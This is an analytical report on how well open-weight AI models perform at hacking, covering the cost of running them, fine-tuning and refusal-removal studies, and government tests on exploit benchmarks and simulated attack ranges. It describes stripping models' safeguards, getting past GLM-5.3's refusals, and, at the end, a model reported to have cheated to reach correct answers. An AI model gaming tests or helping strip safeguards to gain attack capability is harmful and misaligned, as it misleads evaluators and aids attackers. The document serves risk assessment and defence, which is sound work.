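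Training is a one-off expense, but the cost of running a model grows with use, as Alderson (2026) explains in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, an analysis of AI companies' profits. The same is true for someone running a downloaded copy, who first needs a machine with enough memory.

Compression greatly reduces the memory needed to store and run a model. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight to take up fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can have 65,536 values, a 4-bit weight 16, and a 2-bit weight only four. Each small group of weights gets its own scale, which keeps rounding errors down.

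| Bits per weight | Memory for 744 billion weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 19 |
| 8 | 744 GB | 10 |
| 4 | 372 GB | 5 |
| 2 | 186 GB | 3 |

These figures are minimums because the scales also take up some memory, as does the text the model is working on, which can need a lot when an agent reads a large program. Servers usually hold eight chips, so in practice a user would rent one server for the 4-bit version and two for the 8-bit version.

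Eight-bit copies usually perform almost as well as the original, 4-bit copies perform a little worse, and 2-bit copies are often obviously damaged. Small losses can add up in long tasks. If an agent must take 200 steps and compression lowers its chance of getting each one right from 99.9% to 99.5%, its chance of making no mistakes falls from 82% to 37%. The effect is probably milder in practice because real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it might not show up at all in a short quiz.

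A high-end personal computer can barely hold the full model. An Apple desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory, which jyn prices from around $9,500, can hold a 2-bit copy. A 4-bit copy would need two of these machines linked together. Most people would do better with GLM-5.3-Flash, which jyn estimates runs on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. One tester got about 20 tokens a second from it on an Nvidia machine costing roughly $6,000.

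At that speed, the machine could generate about 1.7 million tokens a day if it ran nonstop. That is plenty for one patient user, but an attacker who wanted to examine hundreds of programs at once would need much more hardware.

### Renting chips or buying tokens

A server with eight chips, each rented at $2 an hour, costs $16 an hour, $384 a day or about $11,500 a month. It can run a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3. Running an 8-bit copy on two servers would cost twice as much. The user can load a modified version and shut the servers down when the job is finished, so a weekend's work on one server costs under $800.

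Hosted access is much cheaper for small jobs. The host keeps the model loaded and shares each server among many customers, so customers don't have to pay for idle chips. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, and sells subscriptions from $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Renting a server costs $384 a day, which would buy 87 million output tokens at Z.ai's price. Renting would be cheaper only if the server generated more than about 1,000 tokens a second all day, or fewer once input charges are counted.

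Hosted output is also cheap compared with that of the leading closed models. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 per million tokens, nearly six times Z.ai's price. Part of the difference is profit. Alderson guesses that computing costs about $2.50 of a $25 price and the other 90% is margin. This is an outsider's rough calculation, but it suggests that Z.ai could charge its low price without a subsidy.

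At these prices, buying a computer looks like a poor investment. The GLM-5.3-Flash output that the $6,000 machine can generate in a day would cost $7.60 at Z.ai's output price for the full model. Even with free electricity, it would take over two years to recover the purchase price. Counting input tokens would shorten this, perhaps by a lot, because agents read far more than they write. People who still choose to buy the hardware do so mainly for privacy and control.

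Attackers may value renting bare chips or running a model at home, because a company that hosts the model can watch and ban its customers much as the developer of a closed model can. A company that rents out only the chips sees much less of what its customers do, though it can still act on a complaint or a suspicious payment, and nobody can stop a model running on a home computer.

### How fast running costs fall

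In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 task would cost about $7.70 a year later and 60 cents the year after. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents.

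Most of this fall comes from new models that do the same work with less computation. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.3 and kept using it would gain only from cheaper chips and better software for running it. Improvements in chips alone increase the computation available per dollar about 1.5-fold each year. To get the full 13-fold saving, attackers would need developers to keep publishing better small models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3-Flash. Long hacking tasks also may not be getting cheaper as quickly as exam questions, which a model can answer in a single response.

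### Whom the costs still stop

A curious individual can now afford to use a capable model through an $18 subscription, which costs less than many video games. Someone without much skill may still fail to turn the model's output into a working attack, and the host may notice the attempt. A person with several thousand dollars in savings can avoid the host by running a smaller or heavily compressed model at home, but it will be slower and somewhat less capable.

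A small criminal group can afford to rent a server for the 4-bit model. The rent of $11,500 a month is a significant expense, but one successful extortion could pay for years of it. States and large companies can buy the hardware to run an uncompressed copy in private.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks critics of open weights make access sound too easy. Lambert argues that downloading the weights doesn't reproduce what a model can do in its developer's hands, because the user also needs the computing power and the surrounding software. *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises the argument. Given these prices, the point about computing power is weak for a single agent but much stronger for a large operation. A thousand agents, each writing 20 tokens a second around the clock, would cost about $7,600 a day for output alone at Z.ai's price,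 and a host would probably notice them. The need for surrounding software makes this harder for novices, but people can share that software as easily as they share modified weights.

Running costs also limit which targets are worth attacking. Suppose each attempt costs $20, close to the hosted price of one of Anthropic's test exploits, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The attacker then spends an average of $2,000 per success, which may be worthwhile for a hospital but not for a family's home computer. If the cost of an attempt fell 13-fold, the attacker would spend about $150 per success, and many households and small businesses would become worth attacking.

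## Whether fine-tuning adds hacking skill

Fine-tuning can make a model better at hacking, but the gain depends heavily on what the model could already do. In 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on hacking puzzles and found no clear improvement. Other teams have doubled the scores of weaker models, in one case for about $121 of computing. Most of those gains were on one kind of task, and an attacker could often have gained the same skill by downloading a better model.

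### Willingness and ability

A model can be useless to an attacker because it refuses to help, or because it tries and fails. Removing its safeguards makes it willing but leaves it no better at hacking. As a rough guide:

share of requests completed = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate

Suppose a model has the skill to complete half of an attacker's requests but refuses 90% of them, so it completes 5%. Cutting the refusal rate to 10% would raise this to 45% without adding any skill. If training instead made the model succeed at every request it didn't refuse, but left the refusal rate at 90%, it would complete only 10%.

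Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker less if the model seldom refuses. The news site Forkast reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped testers develop exploits "without pushback", and Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests with little effort. An attacker who wants more help from models like these has to make them more capable.

Researchers can separate willingness from ability by testing three versions of a model: the released one, one with its refusals removed, and one that has also been trained in the dangerous skill. Any difference between the first two is due to willingness, and any further gain in the third is new ability.

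### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model by trying to fine-tune it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this process, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with expert staff, good systems for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could extensively fine-tune a released one. That sounds more like a government agency or a well-funded company than a typical criminal gang. The researchers simulated this adversary using OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers could match.

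They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost none of them. Light tuning of this kind did not harm its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, from high-school to college level. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions.

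For the final test, the researchers held back a set of professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The medium range imitated an online shop and required the attacker to exploit several weaknesses and move from machine to machine.

The training raised the model's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's closed model o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on every hacking test. All the models scored 0% on the cyber ranges unless the researchers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues did not test any people, but they expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

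They also tried other methods, such as fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and having gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. None added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also try each challenge repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would then need 14 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so Wallace and colleagues replaced *k* with *k*^α, where an α below 1 makes later attempts count for less. Using the fitted curve, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

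The cost of 367 attempts would not deter many attackers. If each attempt produced 100,000 tokens, they would cost about $160 in total, even at Z.ai's output price for GLM-5.3, a much larger model. Detection is a bigger problem, because hundreds of failed break-ins on a live system would probably set off an alarm. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can fail repeatedly without alerting anyone.

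### Why the training added so little

The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not improve its scores. These tests therefore don't measure how much refusals would slow down someone making more obviously criminal requests.

Browsing made little difference either. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and it found something helpful by browsing only 4% of the time.

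Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, underused the hints and gave up too early on approaches that might have worked. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general-purpose agent, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on a few hundred puzzles added so little.

In biology, by contrast, the trained model improved substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, it went from refusing almost everything to scoring above the experts' baseline. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from browsing, neither of which helped with hacking.

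### How far the result applies

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. Their training set was small, with many cryptography puzzles but no real flaws unknown to the software's makers. They also ran the model with simple supporting software, although other researchers had got better results from systems that track progress and delegate parts of a task.

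The study is also weak evidence about marginal risk in hacking. Its hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so the results don't show how gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models. The researchers also didn't give any other model the same training, which might have shown whether gpt-oss was unusually hard to improve.

OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, because it was deciding whether to release its own model. The original version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the results contributed to that decision. A later version, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, says instead that the results led the authors to believe the "net new harm" was limited. Still, OpenAI published a method that others can criticise and repeat, which is more useful than an assurance alone.

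The biggest limit of this evidence is the age of the model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Results from an open-weight model that could not finish an easy cyber range in 2025 are weak evidence of how much training would improve a model like GLM-5.2.

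It is hard to predict whether a stronger model would gain more or less from fine-tuning. It has less room to improve, but reinforcement learning also works better on it, because the method requires some successes to reward. A batch of eight attempts contains a success less than 1% of the time if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and 57% of the time if it succeeds once in ten. gpt-oss scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints, so it would have had almost nothing to learn from in training on similar ranges, while a model that sometimes finishes them could learn much more.

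### Small models and narrow tasks

Some of the largest gains come from very small models. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to do privilege escalation on Linux, the step of an attack in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain full control of it.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on successful examples from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger open-weight model, and then used reinforcement learning. They tested each version on 12 scenarios, ten times per scenario, allowing 20 rounds of commands per run. The original model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Fine-tuning raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger closed model, succeeded in every run.

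The new skill was narrow. Normann and colleagues left one family of weaknesses out of the training, and the final model succeeded in only two of ten runs in the scenario from that family. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model without this training, succeeded in all ten.

An attacker would have had little reason to do this training, because DeepSeek V4 Flash already succeeded in 99.2% of runs and its weights were public. DeepSeek cost about $0.0047 per success, compared with $0.0021 for the small model, so an attacker would need about 47,000 successful escalations to recover the $121 spent on training. The small model's main advantage was that it takes up 8 gigabytes rather than 160, so it fits on a consumer graphics card.

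The $121 also covers only the training that produced the final model. As with pretraining costs, it leaves out the earlier experiments, in which Normann and colleagues compared six kinds of training examples and four ways of rewarding success before choosing one of each.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) is a closer comparison with OpenAI's study. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 486 successful solutions to 274 capture-the-flag challenges, about as many challenges as OpenAI used. Scores on three sets of tests rose by up to 9.9 percentage points, and the best model solved 31.9% of challenges on the first attempt.

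OpenAI may have seen less improvement because gpt-oss had already had more training as an agent. The Qwen3 models also learned from stronger models' solutions. The best of them improved enough to rival DeepSeek-V3-0324, which had supplied some of those solutions, but it did not go far beyond that model, which anyone could already download.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) also finds that small models with specialised training often match or beat much larger general ones, here in authorised break-ins that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. In one case, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 walkthroughs, using low-rank adaptation, more than doubled its completion rate on a benchmark, to 72.72%.

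Some of these gains may overstate how much hacking skill the models acquired. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that CTF-Dojo accepts a solution for training if it produces the right flag, without checking how the model got there. The training data could therefore include lucky guesses and shortcuts that work only on a particular puzzle, neither of which would help much in a real network.

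### A larger model overtakes its teacher

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that outsiders can add real hacking skill. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. The training examples came from another model, GLM-5.2, which worked through known software flaws using a written procedure for analysing them.

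They tested the result on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real programs. The model receives the code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. All the models had an hour per task and used the same surrounding software.

| Model | Total parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, before training | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% |
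| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, after training | 397 billion | 58.1% |

Unlike the small models, this one clearly outperformed its teacher. GLM-5.2 solved only 46.5% of tasks even with the written procedure, though it had just 15 minutes for each. Yang and colleagues trained the student only on GLM-5.2's successful attempts, as judged by an automatic check. An attacker who wanted this particular skill could therefore have trained a model to do better than either of the larger open-weight models in the comparison.

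The gain may somewhat overstate how much hacking skill fine-tuning added. The training examples and the benchmark come partly from the same public collections of software flaws, so the model may have benefited from practising on very similar problems. The task also covers only part of an exploit. An input that crashes a program proves the flaw exists, but an attacker usually has to do much more work to take control.

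The automatic check can also be wrong. It accepts an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, explains that the check can reject a correct answer if the repair is incomplete, and that unrelated changes between the versions can also affect the result. These errors would add noise to every model's score, but they seem unlikely to account for a gain of 28.5 percentage points.

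Yang and colleagues trained the model on 256 chips. At $2 an hour each, those would cost about $12,300 a day, so a run of several days would cost tens of thousands of dollars, plus the cost of generating the examples. Nobody else has to pay this, because the team released both the trained model and the method. They advised only that someone should verify what users intend to do with the model.

### Gains from the surrounding software

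Attackers can also get better results from a model without changing its weights. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one H100 chip, at an estimated cost of under $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the attacker had no help from experts or stronger models.

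The researchers compared five approaches: making more attempts, allowing more steps in each attempt, having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure, training it on its own successes, and having it redesign the agent's workflow. The original agent solved 58% of 36 high-school-level challenges on the first attempt. The best approach within the budget raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%, or about eight more challenges.

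Rewriting the instructions worked best. Training also helped, even with only 33 successful examples, but it used such a small budget less efficiently. Longer training also made the model's answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

The 40% figure needs careful reading because it compares a single attempt by the original agent with the best of several attempts by the improved one. Wei and colleagues stress that retrying works only when the attacker can start afresh each time, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. A login page that locks the account after a few failures doesn't allow this. The attacker has to improve the agent before attacking such a target, which takes more computing.

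This result is consistent with OpenAI's. The challenges were much easier than the professional ones, and retrying quickly raises a model's score when it already solves more than half of the tasks. In both studies, a few hundred dollars' worth of extra attempts would help an attacker more on easy problems than on hard ones.

In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to plan attacks on CyberGym tasks, which a larger model then carried out. The planner has about 3 billion active parameters and writes a short strategy that covers, for example, which part of the program to inspect and what sort of input to try. They trained it on 260 tasks and tested it on 200 others.

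With the closed model GPT-5.5 doing the work, they got these results:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.5% |
| Eight independent attempts | 63.0% |
| Repeated attempts, with notes on earlier failures | 77.0% |
| Repeated attempts, with notes and the trained planner | 84.5% |

Most of the improvement came from retrying and keeping notes, neither of which requires training. The planner added the last 7.5 percentage points. It helped the open-weight model GLM-5.1 more, raising its score from 58.5% to 71.0%.

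Du and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of these models is choosing what to try next. In another of their tests, a good written strategy raised the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller closed model, from 23.5% to 39.5%. Giving the model the benchmark's own solution raised its score to only 32.0%. If strategy is the main weakness, an outsider can improve a huge model by training a small one to advise it, which takes far less computing than training the huge model.

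This also makes it difficult to tell how much of a model's hacking skill is in its weights. GLM-5.2 solved 43.3% of CyberGym tasks in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, while the older GLM-5.1 solved 58.5% in the one by Du and colleagues, even before they added the planner. GLM-5.1 probably scored higher because the studies used different software, time limits and sets of tasks, not because it is the better hacker.

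*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) also compares systems that differ in several ways. A fully autonomous system with Claude Opus 4.8 broke into all three practice targets, while an older system with the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and a human helper finished only one. The researchers say they can't explain the difference in results, because the model, the software, the degree of autonomy and how the system stored its findings all changed.

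### Whether outsiders can match a developer

Z.ai has shown how much hacking skill a developer can add through post-training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits, while GLM-5.3, which has the same base model, scored 54.4%. Outsiders have access to the same kind of base model, so it matters how Z.ai achieved this gain.

Accounts of how Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 differ. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on hacking tasks in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated cybersecurity model, and that the skill appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning to longer and more varied programming tasks.

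Both could be true if hacking was one part of a much broader programme. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the hacking practice contributed.

The source of the gain would affect how easily others could copy it. If it came mostly from practice at hacking, a small team could use public records of software flaws, much as Yang and colleagues did. Copying a gain that came mostly from broad training as a programmer and agent would take thousands of varied tasks and the systems to run them. OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed mainly because of poor general agent skills, which favours the broad explanation, at least for long tasks.

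Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Suppose an outsider wanted a model the size of GLM-5.3 to make 100,000 practice attempts of 100,000 tokens each.

1. The attempts would produce 10 billion tokens, which would cost $44,000 at Z.ai's output price.
2. Training on those tokens would take 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰, or 2.4 × 10²¹ operations.
3. At the chip speed and price used for pretraining, that is about 1,700 chip-hours, or $3,300.

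The actual cost could easily be several times higher, because agents also read a lot of text, large models need many chips at once, and some runs fail. But even $500,000 would fit within the budget of OpenAI's hypothetical adversary, and it would be only about 5% of the estimated cost of pretraining the model.

The table sets the main results side by side. Each row uses a different test, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.

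| Source | What changed | Score before | Score after | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Training of gpt-oss-120b | No clear change | No clear change | Adversary's budget of $1 million or more |
| Normann and colleagues | Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | 40.8% | 93.3% | $121 for the final training |
| Yang and colleagues | Training of Qwen 3.5 | 29.6% | 58.1% | 256 chips |
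| Wei and colleagues | Mainly instructions and retries | 58% | At least 81% | Under $36 |
| Du and colleagues | A trained planner for GLM-5.1 | 58.5% | 71.0% | Training of a small model only |
| KrASIA | Z.ai's post-training of GLM-5.3 | 24.4% | 54.4% | Undisclosed |

Expertise and suitable practice tasks are harder to get than chips. Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of their biology data took more skill than a novice would have. Hacking data is easier to assemble, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Setting up a practice challenge can take an expert an hour, but Zhuo and colleagues built a tool that does it in half a second on average. Over 98% of the tool's challenges ran reliably.

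In 2023, Chan and colleagues doubted that a malicious group could find the data to add a dangerous skill to a model. That doubt no longer seems justified for finding and triggering known kinds of software flaws, but it is still reasonable for complete attacks on defended networks, where practice environments are harder to build and models succeed less often. KrASIA reports that Z.ai describes GLM-5.3 as better at finding and verifying flaws than at deep exploitation or complete operations.

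Most criminals would still do better to wait for the next open-weight release. GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 within a few months, and users got its extra skill for free. Custom training makes more sense for a government or another patient attacker that wants skills its targets' defenders can't also download.

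## What open-weight models can do in hacking tests

The strongest open-weight models can turn some known software flaws into working exploits almost as often as the best closed model of spring 2026. They are less reliable at long attacks on simulated networks, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed one in July. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to compromise six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but a similar effort against Chrome failed. By most estimates, open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

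### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in the British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which the researchers thought were most likely to be the leading open-weight models when they were released.

The first part of the evaluation had 70 tasks that each tested a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. The researchers sorted the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them.

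| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers estimated how far the open models lagged by finding the closed models with the most similar scores and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. Their scores were similar at all four levels, though there were only eight expert tasks, too few to conclude much about the hardest work. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

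The second part was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. On this range, the institute's headline lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 well but is too short for V4-Pro.

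UK AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has fewer of them and because it is hard to tell why a model has stalled. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check it. The newer figure probably understates the open-weight models' abilities a little, since the researchers made no special effort to improve their performance. Refusals were not much of an obstacle, because V4-Pro declined tasks only occasionally and the researchers asked again when it did.

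### Measuring how good an exploit is

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, the test on which Z.ai later reported a large gain for GLM-5.3.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The grading software runs the exploit and checks it for 16 capabilities. The lowest involve merely reaching or crashing the faulty code. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which means that the attacker can make the program run anything they like. The score is the share of capabilities the model achieved:

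score = capabilities achieved ÷ (41 × 16)

GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% is equivalent to about 140 of the 656 possible capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, scored 57.2%, or about 375. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave access only to selected defenders. CAISI also tested the models on difficult capture-the-flag challenges from CTF-Archive, a public collection.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
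|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | No result | About 32% |

For hacking, these results don't support Axios's report in June that GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivalled those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

CAISI disabled the monitoring and filtering around the closed models, so their scores measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores, which rules out the worst configuration mistakes.

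To combine results from several tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, both in points on the same scale. In a simple version, the chance of success is:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model 400 points better has ten times the odds of success, so it succeeds about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that took different tests, and CAISI used it to estimate V4-Pro's score on CTF-Archive from a subset of the challenges.

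On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. UK AISI got the same result on its narrow tasks, so the finding doesn't depend on one institute's choice of tests. However, a single scale can hide differences between skills. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the capture-the-flag challenges but did much worse at building exploits, which is the only result that matters to someone who wants an exploit.

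CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was more likely to refuse a request that openly stated a malicious purpose. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

### Kimi K3 completes a simulated attack

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together between those dates and found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

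Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. A true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly produce this result. If the rate were 10%, an attacker would need seven attempts for a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. The best closed models finished six or seven runs in ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed a second British range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before.

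UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the successful run that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The range is easier than most real networks in three important ways: nobody is defending it, the attacker faces no consequences for setting off an alert, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists.

Kimi K3 was less impressive at writing difficult exploits than at moving through badly configured networks, which is a different skill. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same comparison, and never achieved arbitrary code execution. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

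### GLM-5.3 closes the gap in exploit building

Within weeks, an open-weight model could do both. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios. Baptista and Chen report that the company presented the launch as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws in real programs, which put the model above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

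On 17 September, CAISI published an independent assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The model averaged about 9.8 of 16 points, or 61%, on ExploitBench when CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw.

In Anthropic's own tests, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues got working exploits from GLM-5.3 in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and from Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). Chance alone would often produce a difference that small.

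Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous. That is a reason for caution about its claim that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against protected Claude models. It is a weaker reason to doubt the exploit results, because Anthropic gained nothing commercially by reporting that a free model nearly equals one it considered too dangerous for general release. CAISI's high score for GLM-5.3 also supports the exploit results.

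The change had been quick. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. No other model had done so on any of the flaws in the standard versions of the test. The only other success was on two flaws and required proprietary supporting software.

### A test that almost missed the improvement

On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that the spread of advanced exploit-building to open-weight models was still limited. When it first ran GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench in the same way, the model averaged 0.61 out of 16 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. That score placed GLM-5.3 among the weakest models the institute had tested.

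GLM-5.3 at first submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws in a test by IPA's AI safety institute, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. The institute then changed three settings that controlled how its software handled the model's reasoning and ran the test again. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, with at least one for every flaw.

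| Model | Average score (of 16) | Flaws where it reached the top level | Flaws where it reached at least the middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

At the top level, the model controls what the program does next. GLM-5.3 reached this level in eight cases and achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of them, with a single attempt at each flaw. The comparison with Opus 4.8 may make GLM-5.3 look relatively stronger than it is, because the institute seems to have reused an earlier score for Opus 4.8, and CAISI's figure for that model is higher, equivalent to 6.1 points.

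GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also varies from tester to tester. The Japanese institute got 17.5% with its first settings and 21.0% with the revised ones, CAISI got 21.4%, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives 24%, and Z.ai reports 24.4%. So differences of a few points between models mean little. GLM-5.3's scores of 52% to 61% are well above that range.

The first Japanese result would have been badly misleading if the institute had published it without checking the logs. More generally, a low score under one set of conditions does not show that a model lacks the skill, because anyone who has the weights can change the settings, tools and instructions until the model works.

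### Long attacks and remembered code

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three of them at least once. In those three, it moved between machines, wrote and repaired its own tools, and reached the target data.

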